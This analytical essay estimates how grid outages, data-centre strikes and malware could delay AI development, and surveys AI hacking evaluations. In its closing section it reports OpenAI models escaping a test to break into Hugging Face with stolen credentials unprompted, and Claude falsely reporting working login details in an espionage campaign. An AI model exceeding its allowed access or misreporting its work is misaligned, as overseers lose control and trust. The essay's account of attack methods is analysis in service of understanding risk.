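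A transfer of about the same size followed on 17 February 2025, according to PJM. The third, on 22 July 2026, was more than twice as large. A wire pulled free on another line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made a connection overheat. About 3,800 megawatts of load, nearly 4% of what PJM was supplying at the time, moved to backup generation. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. In preliminary findings presented at the same meeting, the local utility reported that customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

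These events are good evidence that data centres can switch to backup on a very large scale. They are weaker evidence about AI training, because it isn't clear from the reports how many of the sites were training models. They also don't show whether backup could last for days.

When many data centres switch to backup power at once, they can endanger the grid. The sudden drop in demand raises the grid's frequency, and it also raises the voltage because less power is flowing through the lines. In 2026, according to PJM, data centres drawing about 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid first, and the resulting high voltage caused a second group to disconnect. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

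Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of PJM's operating committee, complained that the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. PJM expects standards in 2027 that would require them to stay connected through brief disturbances. Texas has had similar trouble with cryptocurrency miners. Mughees and colleagues count 26 events there between January 2023 and September 2025 in which more than 100 megawatts disconnected.

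The 2024 and 2026 events didn't cause a blackout, but a larger event might. A blackout would be a poor way to hold back AI, because the data centres that triggered it would already be running on their own generators while homes and hospitals lost power.

### What an outage costs a training run

A training run saves checkpoints regularly because chips and other parts often fail. Saving more often reduces the work lost in a failure, but each save may pause the training. Engineers use a simple formula to choose how often to save.

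Suppose each save takes C minutes, failures happen every M minutes on average, and the run saves every τ minutes. Saving then uses up about C/τ of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and wastes τ/2 minutes of work, so failures cost about τ/2M of the time. The total is:

share of time lost ≈ C/τ + τ/2M

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) notes that the loss is lowest when the two are equal. Setting C/τ equal to τ/2M gives the best interval:

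τ ≈ √(2CM)

If a save takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take up about 5.3% of the time, a total of about 10.5%. The formula assumes that failures happen at random and leaves out the time needed to restart. If each restart took ten minutes, restarts would take up another 5.6% of the time.

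Engineers don't always choose the best interval between saves. Lablup's cluster failed about every 56 hours. By the formula, it should have saved every 45 minutes during the main phase of training, but it saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes. The estimated loss was still only 2.2%, because failures were rare and saves were quick.

Operators of a training run already expect many interruptions, and a blackout adds one more. A six-hour outage takes up about 0.3% of a 90-day run (2,160 hours). The run also loses the work done since its last checkpoint and the time it needs to restart. Even if restarting took another six hours, the outage and restart together would take up less than 0.6% of the run.

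Hackers would need to cause 36 separate six-hour outages to delay the run by nine days, or 10%. That is about one outage every two or three days, and no known attacker has come close to that pace. If slow restarts stretched each delay to 12 hours, 18 outages would be enough.

This calculation depends on an intact checkpoint. Wiper malware that reached the storage system could destroy the saved copies, and the company might then have to repeat weeks of training unless it kept other copies where the malware couldn't reach them. Keeping copies in the memory of neighbouring machines makes recovery from a single broken machine very fast, but those copies would disappear if the whole site lost power.

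### Failure is already routine

Large AI training runs are often interrupted. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days while Meta was training its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Even so, more than 90% of the run's time went to useful training. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics quotes Meta as saying that software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant help from staff.

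The worked example also had a failure every three hours, but it lost at least 10.5% of its time, not counting restarts. Meta lost less than 10% in total, so each of its saves probably paused training for less than a minute.

Later systems have done better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 chips that spent up to 97% of its time training. The system can save its progress after every training step, which slows the job by less than 0.9%. Other developers commonly save every half-hour or every 100 steps.

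Meta has since trained on about 32,000 chips with 95 to 97% effective training time, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight chips per server, that would be one every 2.6 hours, only slightly more often than for Llama 3, although the newer run had twice as many chips.

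At about 100,000 chips, however, the usual method leaves only 44% of the time for training, because something fails every 18 minutes and restarting the whole job takes about ten minutes. Meta instead divided the chips into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out and catches up later while the others continue. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

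| Training run or cluster | Chips | Average time between failures | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup's cluster, 2025 | 504 | 56 hours | About 98%, not counting restarts |
| ByteDance, reported 2025 | 9,600 | Not given | Up to 97% |
| Meta's Llama 3, 2024 | Up to 16,384 | About 3 hours | Over 90% |
| Meta, reported 2026 | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95 to 97% |
| Meta, restarting everything | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
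| Meta, restarting one group | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

A run on 100,000 chips therefore has to survive about 80 failures a day even without an attack. Developers have had to automate recovery for commercial reasons, and the same tools help after an outage. But most failures involve one machine, which a spare can replace, while a blackout may stop every machine at a site at once and make spares in the same building useless. *PHOENIX* (2026), which proposes another way to replace failed machines quickly, also cautions that failures in large runs may come in bursts. Meta's groups are in different buildings, so some could continue if one building lost power, but the buildings are close together and a regional blackout might affect them all.

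Faults that corrupt the calculations without stopping them can be harder to deal with. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by such faults to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. The checkpoints may also contain corrupted values, so engineers may need to go back to an earlier one than they would after a power cut. Attackers could use malware to cause such faults, as with the engineering calculations mentioned earlier.

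### When the building itself is damaged

Checkpoints preserve the work, but the company still needs somewhere to continue it. In the March 2026 strikes, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that water used to put out the fires added to the damage. Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage", according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

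Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones, far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, says the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, so the separation didn't protect the region. Amazon told customers to restore their systems from remote copies and move to other regions. Several banks and the ride-hailing company Careem had outages. Some customers couldn't legally move their data abroad, so they had to wait.

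Chan, writing within days of the strikes, described the disruption as localised and limited, while Christian, writing in mid-April, called it regional and global. Both say the serious outages were in the Gulf, and all of Christian's examples are from there.

An AI developer could send a checkpoint to another region, but might struggle to find chips to continue the run. Unlike a bank's website, which needs only a few ordinary servers, a large training run needs tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network, and most such clusters are already busy. The company could interrupt another project to make room, so it would lose computing power even if it saved the run. How much this would slow a country's AI development depends on how much computing power the country has elsewhere.

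### The claim that a cheap attack could close a site for months

Harris and Harris (2025) claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion AI data centre out of action for more than six months. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, and say the threat is missing from every widely cited assessment they know of.

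Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces and intelligence personnel. One special forces operator estimated that a strike on a key component would cost under $20,000, given the necessary parts. When asked how long it would take to get the facility running again, the site's security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." Both headline figures are therefore guesses by individual experts.

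Readers can't check either guess, because the public version redacts the method, the component and most of the security lead's explanation. Those details matter because the site might reopen much sooner if it had a spare or could work around the broken part. If only some of the building depended on that part, the rest could keep running. There may be good security reasons for the redactions, but they also prevent other engineers from pointing out mistakes.

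Parts of the claim are plausible. Harris and Harris say that many critical components are on back order for several years. Song and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that average waits for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. An operator who lost such equipment and had no spare could easily wait six months for a replacement. The strikes in the Gulf also confirm that fairly cheap weapons can badly damage expensive data centres.

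An operator told Harris and Harris that simple, inexpensive additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack. They also accept that a government could use special powers to shorten the wait for parts considerably, though they think the remaining delay could still decide a race. A company or government that heeded the warning could therefore have reduced the danger since 2025, and outsiders might not know.

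Press coverage added little independent confirmation. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, reports that the brothers also heard about an attempted attack on a component at a similar data centre, which would have closed the site for months if successful. This account also comes from their unnamed sources. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that Chinese intelligence outmatches the defences of American AI companies, but his example was the theft of Nvidia's secrets, which has little to do with sabotaging a data centre.

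The claim is probably right that some sites had a weak point that would take months to repair, but it doesn't establish that most leading sites do, or that the attack would work as cheaply as the operator thought. Harris and Harris make the claim about physical destruction, in a chapter on physical security. They warn separately about sabotaged components and control equipment, but give no public estimate of how long those could close a site. To have the same effect as a physical attack, malware would have to use the equipment's own controls to break it, which was the hard part of what Stuxnet did at Natanz.

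## How long would lost chips or computers delay AI?

A data centre that closes for six months delays the work inside it, but its owner may have other sites, and the industry installs new chips all the time. The delay to AI overall depends on how much computing power is lost, how soon new chips replace it, and how much developers can achieve with the rest. Losing most of a country's AI chips at once might delay its AI development by a few months to a few years. Stoppages like those malware has caused so far would delay it by days or weeks.

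### Why growth makes up for a loss

If the number of new computers that arrive each year is large compared with the number already installed, a single loss soon stops mattering much.

Suppose a project's compute doubles every year. One day it loses 90% of its computers, but chip production and construction continue exactly as planned. Count its compute just before the loss as 1. Without the loss, it would have 2^t after t years. With the loss it has 2^t − 0.9, since every new chip still arrives and only the destroyed ones are missing. To see how far behind it is, find the date when it would have had this much compute without the loss, and count the years since then:

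years behind = t − log₂(2^t − 0.9)

| Time since the loss | Compute without the loss | Compute with the loss | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 | 3.32 years |
| 1 year | 2 | 1.1 | 0.86 years |
| 2 years | 4 | 3.1 | 0.37 years |
| 3 years | 8 | 7.1 | 0.17 years |

The loss sets the project's compute back to its level more than three years earlier. Within a year the project has more compute than before the loss, and after three years it is only two months behind its original plan. The delay shrinks because the destroyed computers, though nearly all the project had at the time, would have been only about 11% of what it planned to have three years later.

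The project also makes up some of the delay while it works towards its next target. At the end of the first year it is 0.86 years behind schedule, but it reaches the compute planned for that date about 0.54 years late.

The table leaves out the work that the missing computers would have done in the meantime. In the first year, the project would do about 62% less computation than planned. If progress depends on all the computation a project has done, and not just on its current size, the project would still be 0.38 years behind after three years, more than twice the figure in the table.

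Most of the example's assumptions favour the project: new chips arrive on time, investors keep paying, and there are buildings and electricity for every chip. If the loss included the buildings, new chips might wait in warehouses for months. The example overstates the loss in one way, by assuming the destroyed chips would have run forever, when the project would have retired some of them within a few years.

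AI compute has recently grown faster than in this example. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. If the stock of compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, a project that lost 90% of its compute would be about six months behind after one year and two months behind after two.

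Leading developers have grown faster still. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Its computing power rose by more, because the chips improved too. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year.

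A company growing this fast would soon make up for a loss that affected only itself, because it could outbid others for new chips. If every developer lost computers at once, they would all be bidding for the same limited output, and on average could recover only as fast as the chip industry could supply new chips.

### When chip production stops

Existing computers keep running when chip production halts. In the example with yearly doubling, a week's output adds only about 1.3% to the stock. A one-week halt would leave the project a week behind at first and, if production then returned to the planned level, about half a week behind a year later. Chipmakers can also make up lost output, as TSMC mostly did within weeks of its 2018 outbreak. A halt of a few days might not delay any data centre if chips were already going unused for lack of buildings or power.

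A long halt uses up these reserves. The number of chips lost also rises each month, because output was supposed to keep growing. In the example, the chips lost in the first month of a halt equal about 6% of the original stock, and those lost in the twelfth month equal about 11%. By the end of the year the project has half the compute it had planned and is a full year behind.

If construction of new fabs continued during the halt, production could resume at the level originally planned for that date, and the project would gradually catch up. If the halt also stopped fab expansion, production would resume at its old level and all later growth in compute would come a year late, so the project would never recover the lost year.

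### A model of strikes on AI hardware

The most detailed public estimate of such delays comes from a quantitative model, published in 2026, of how long physical strikes on AI hardware would delay the United States or China in developing superintelligence.

The calculation begins with a target, the amount of effective compute needed to train an AI system that reaches a particular milestone, such as superintelligence. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as much computation to reach the same result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

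The model then projects each country's hardware from a forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters. It gives China about 14% of the world's AI compute, falling to 9% by the time of the attack. Another component, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how quickly algorithms improve as compute grows. To find the delay, the model removes part of a country's hardware, runs the projection again and compares the dates on which the country reaches its target.

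The scenarios range from a single attack to a campaign that destroys 90% of a country's AI compute and then 90% of everything it adds each month. The overall delay is roughly one to five years. No scenario caused a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. A one-off loss of 50 to 90% of existing compute had very little effect on the timeline if production continued, for the same reason as in the simple example.

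The delays are limited partly because the model includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Algorithms eventually improve so quickly that a hardware shortage can't hold back the project for long. In this analysis, strikes can therefore delay superintelligence but not prevent it, which matters for deterrence.

These figures are rough because they depend on forecasts of hardware, algorithms and automated research several years ahead, and nobody has observed the kind of acceleration the model includes. If AI speeds up research less than the model assumes, the surviving hardware would take longer to reach the same target, and the delay could exceed three years.

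### Pooling what survives

A government could also offset the loss by giving most of the surviving computers to one project. In the model, the government takes 90% of the country's remaining compute, and of whatever is built later, and gives it to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay in one of the model's more severe scenarios. After a smaller attack, the leading project may end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

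A leading AI developer could have more compute for research after an attack than before it, if it received most of the computers that survived. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer might have 12% of its country's compute and use 37% of that to serve customers, the share the model assumes for a leading company. That would leave about 7.6% of the national total for research. If an attack destroyed 90% of everyone's computers, the developer would have 1.2% of the original total. If it then received nine-tenths of the surviving compute, it would have 9% of the original total, all for research.

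Pooling would probably work less well in practice. The computers would be spread across many buildings, on networks that weren't designed to run a single job together. Google's AI chips and Nvidia's need different software. The government would have to take computers from companies that were using them, perhaps against their will, and everyone who relied on those companies' services would lose access to them. The model's charts show pooling in the same month as the attack, which seems very fast.

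Pooling would also help less if the leading developers already had most of the compute. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple it every year, while the world's total, including theirs, triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. A developer that had 40% of its country's compute couldn't get back to that level by pooling after a 90% loss, because it would receive only 9% of what the country had before.

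### Would companies keep building?

Both the simple example and the strike model assume that companies keep building at the planned pace. But according to the analysis behind the model, many investors and insurers wouldn't want to fund or insure new facilities that could also be attacked. A government might pay instead if it thought AI was important enough.

The delay depends heavily on whether chip production keeps growing. If new chips kept arriving at the same rate as on the day of the 90% loss in the first example, the project would be 1.3 years behind after one year and 1.9 years behind after three. Most of the three-year delay would come from the missing growth, since the project would be 1.4 years behind by then even if no computers were lost.

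Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier AI compute. This argument concerns ordinary conditions, and investors might behave very differently after an attack. But the industry was already spending close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and even if spending stopped growing, the stock of compute could keep growing for years. Each dollar also buys about 30% more computing power every year, so production could still grow if spending stayed flat.

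### How far can better algorithms replace lost chips?

Developers could also compensate by using their remaining chips more efficiently. How much this would help depends on how much of AI's progress comes from algorithms.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and one year's rise was about the size of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To separate the effect of algorithms from the effect of compute, they used this equation:

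capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family used the same training method but different amounts of compute, which isolated the effect of compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.3 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

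So if training compute had stayed the same, better algorithms would still have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, instead of the usual 0.55. A year without growth in training compute would then delay progress by about five and a half months. This estimate is very uncertain, because Ho and colleagues' range for progress with fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which would put the delay between one and ten months.

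The same equation implies that a developer that had to train its next model with a tenth of the planned compute would lose about 0.39 units of capability, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests a longer delay, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. It also points out that most algorithmic advances made in either the US or China soon spread to the other, so a developer short of chips could use its rivals' ideas, at least if those rivals had not lost their own chips.

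Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms even more credit, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶.

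At typical efficiency, roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. That many chips would provide about 0.2% of the AI compute that was probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. If nine-tenths of the world's AI chips disappeared, a run of this size would still need only about 2% of the rest, though those chips would have to be on one fast network.

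The strongest models may need more than this. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones could have used more. A single training run is also only a small part of the work. Researchers need chips to test many ideas that fail before they find one worth using in a large model. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

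This weakens the idea that algorithms can simply replace lost chips, because a loss of chips would slow the search for better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that estimates the effect:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute fell by 90% and labour stayed the same, software would improve at about 35% of its previous speed. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that, at the previous speed, better algorithms alone could make up for a tenfold loss of compute in 1.3 years. At 35% of that speed, it would take about 3.7 years if no new chips arrived in the meantime.

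Progress may slow even more than that, because "labour" in the formula includes work by AI systems, which also run on chips. In the extreme case where AI did all the research and lost 90% of its chips too, progress would fall to 10% of its previous speed. Developers could reduce the slowdown by moving chips from customers to research, as in the strike model. None of these figures is precise, because the exponents are only one way to describe how research works.

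Some algorithms also work better at larger scales. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A developer that lost hardware and had to train smaller models would lose part of this benefit. Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale because they didn't have enough data to test this. The assumption probably causes only a modest error for a 90% loss, which reduces the scale tenfold.

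Anthropic has also called compute "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier AI models, though it did so in a policy paper supporting US controls on chip exports, which gave it a reason to stress the value of chips. This is consistent with Kaplan's view of algorithms, because better algorithms can account for most of the recent progress while researchers still need a lot of compute to find them. After a large loss of hardware, a developer could carry on for a while with the algorithms it already had, but its progress would probably slow.

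### Halted computers come back

All these estimates of long delays are for destroyed computers. Malware has usually stopped machines temporarily and left them intact, which causes a much shorter delay. If malware halted 90% of a developer's computers for two weeks before staff restored them all, the developer would lose the equivalent of 1.8 weeks of its normal computation, plus the time needed to restart. If the same computers had been destroyed, the developer would still be about ten months behind a year later, even in the example where production continued as planned.

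Malware could cause a longer delay if it damaged machines so badly that their owners had to replace them. The Viasat attack did this to many modems, but no public report describes malware doing it to a large number of AI chips. The strike model's delay of one to five years is therefore best read as what might happen if malware did as much damage as a bombing campaign, which it has never come close to doing.

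The strike model covers only hardware, so it may leave out some of the delay a cyberattack would cause. A developer that didn't know how far intruders had got might keep undamaged computers switched off while it checked them, as LG Energy Solution did with its factories. It might also restrict its researchers' access for months afterwards, or repeat experiments because it no longer trusted the results. There is no good estimate of how long this would take.

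Repeated attacks could also keep a developer behind. If compute doubles every year and hackers keep a tenth of a developer's computers out of action at all times, the developer stays about eight weeks behind where it would otherwise be. To keep it a year behind, they would have to keep half of its computers out of action, including new ones.

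## Is AI making such attacks easier?

Keeping half of a developer's computers out of action would take a long series of successful attacks, and until recently each would have needed skilled people. AI can now do much of that work on ordinary office networks, and it has taken control of industrial equipment in a laboratory. There is no public case yet of AI causing a blackout or wrecking heavy machinery.

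### Why cyberattacks have stayed small

States have almost always used cyber weapons for smaller, tactical purposes, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), a RAND paper by a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon. People have long described these weapons as strategic, meaning that they could shape the outcome of a conflict. Sulmeyer gives three reasons why states have rarely used them that way. Attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, complex secrecy rules get in their way, and they can't assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He argues that AI will make strategic attacks more feasible, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts.

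CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also treats labour as the bottleneck. It notes that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which helps to explain why hacking played a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Attacks on operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment, need even more expertise, which has often discouraged hackers from attempting them at all, according to *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026). If AI can supply that expertise, more groups could attempt such attacks.

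AI probably helps less with predicting physical effects. It can read manuals and stolen design files faster than any engineer, and it might build a simulation of a plant from them. But the attacker couldn't be sure the simulation was right without testing it on the real plant, and the files would lack the unwritten knowledge that Slayton described. This uncertainty matters most to an attacker who wants to break a particular machine, because one who only wants to stop production for a while can tolerate a lot of it.

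Governments' own secrecy rules can hinder their attacks. Government hackers who have access to a foreign power company may not be allowed to tell the military planners who would want to use that access. AI could help officials search and combine secret material if the government trusted it with its secrets, but it wouldn't change the rules about who may see what. Criminals don't have this problem, but they have less reason to attack a rival country's AI projects.

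### Tests on ordinary networks

An earlier RAND study tested whether AI can replace some of the missing experts. It gave people eight hours to work on a set of hacking exercises with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Almost nobody solved the harder exercises, including the more technical participants.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs by itself. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck. The targets were vulnerable office-type systems with nobody defending them.

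The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, uses larger simulations called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished it in six of ten attempts.

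AISI also estimates the longest hacking task that models can reliably complete, measured by how long it would take a person. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

The latest result, reported in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is stronger still. It comes from Zero Energy, a range with better security and no deliberately planted way in. Despite its name, the range simulates the office network of a fictional commercial research company, not a power station. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per success, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step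 Change* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer might not get the same results. The range also had no security team, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped design the test, still thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks.

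Safeguards offer only temporary protection if people can soon download equally capable models and run them without safeguards. Downloadable, or open-weight, models trail the best ones by about four to six months, according to AISI reporting cited by KBY Technologies. The NCSC therefore expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027.

### Tests on industrial equipment

All the tests described so far involved ordinary IT. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. The attack on it takes seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack in April because it got stuck on the IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability with OT. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

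The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that the models achieved all eight of the goals they were given and moved a robot arm within minutes. Although the systems were unfamiliar to the models, in one case they needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the industrial controls, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*.

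This is the most direct evidence that AI can reach OT and operate it, but damaging OT is a different task. A robot arm is built to move, so moving one takes much less knowledge of the machine than Stuxnet required. A laboratory test also can't show how the staff of a working plant would react. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has some interest in making the threat look serious.

The security company Frenos tested whether AI could plan, but not carry out, attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that ten models made 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Others did much worse, including some that Frenos considered frontier models, which succeeded 18 to 32% of the time. The best American open-weight model succeeded 5% of the time and the best foreign one 36%.

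Frenos didn't name the models, and it gave them information about the targets that a real attacker would have to collect. The 90% is the share of plans that met the researchers' standard, and nobody knows how many of those would have worked in a real plant. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop attacks on controllers used by water utilities.

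A failed attack can still disrupt a plant. Sabin points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands. Large numbers of AI agents might therefore cause more stoppages, even if few could operate the machines they reached competently. AI developers would then face more short interruptions, which they already handle well.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The company believed the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

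Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so people had to check them. The campaign is an example of the saving in expert labour that Sulmeyer expects, although the estimate of AI's share of the work comes only from Anthropic. The attackers aimed to steal information, and the campaign did not involve OT.

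In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone ordering them to, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability when they found a way onto the internet. They then combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to get in, so that they could complete the test.

The Hugging Face break-in targeted an IT system and didn't damage any machinery, but it shows that AI models can break into a real company's systems even when nobody has told them to. Most of the summer's other cases were less sophisticated. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from several companies reached real systems during tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

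| Test or incident | Did it involve OT? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No | About 30 targets and a small number of successful break-ins |
| RAND's exercises, 2026 | No | An agent solved every exercise, each in under an hour |
| The Last Ones, spring 2026 | No | Up to 6 of 10 attempts succeeded |
| Cooling Tower, spring 2026 | Yes, simulated | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Agents broke into a real company's systems |
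| Booz Allen's laboratory, October 2026 | Yes, real equipment | Models met all 8 goals |
| Frenos's planning test, October 2026 | On paper only | Three of ten models succeeded about 90% of the time |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | No | Two models succeeded in every completed run |

### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and cutting their costs. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools didn't let them do anything that a typical attacker couldn't do without them. The most prominent tool was ARTEX, which the FBI had also warned about.

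A week later, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because in November the NCSC was describing the attacks it had seen, many of which used cheap open-weight models, and in December it was responding to what the strongest models had done in a test.

Attacks that exploit old weaknesses can still do a lot of harm. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has warned that AI can find and exploit such weaknesses on a much larger scale than before (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This is a particular problem for power companies and factories, because testing or upgrading their control systems can interrupt their operations. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical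 infrastructure within two years.

Defenders have AI too, and in some cases developers have given them early access to the strongest models. Experts disagree about which side will gain more. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will, because they can let AI act freely while defenders have to be more careful. Maschmeyer (2026), who also proposed the trilemma described earlier, expects defenders to gain more. He argues that AI is good at detecting intruders but poor at deception, and he sees staying hidden as essential to most cyber operations.

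The Zero Energy test can't settle this, because there was nobody to deceive. The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect attacks of that type, which fits Maschmeyer's argument. But detection only helps if someone responds in time, and the fastest Zero Energy run took a little over five hours. A company whose security staff go home for the weekend might not discover the attack until it was over.

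Speed also doesn't make the damage last longer. CSIS ran a wargame in July 2026 in which an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine played Beijing during a crisis over Taiwan. In the game, its attacks closed or slowed ports on the American West Coast for roughly three to five days, though that figure depends on the game's assumptions. A delay of that length could matter a great deal to an army trying to deploy, but it would hardly affect an AI project that takes years.

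### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to turn the results of hacking tests into estimates of real harm. They modelled nine kinds of attack. One is the disruption of infrastructure, such as an electric utility, by hackers at the second-highest of five levels of ability. Each model multiplies four quantities:

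expected yearly harm = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

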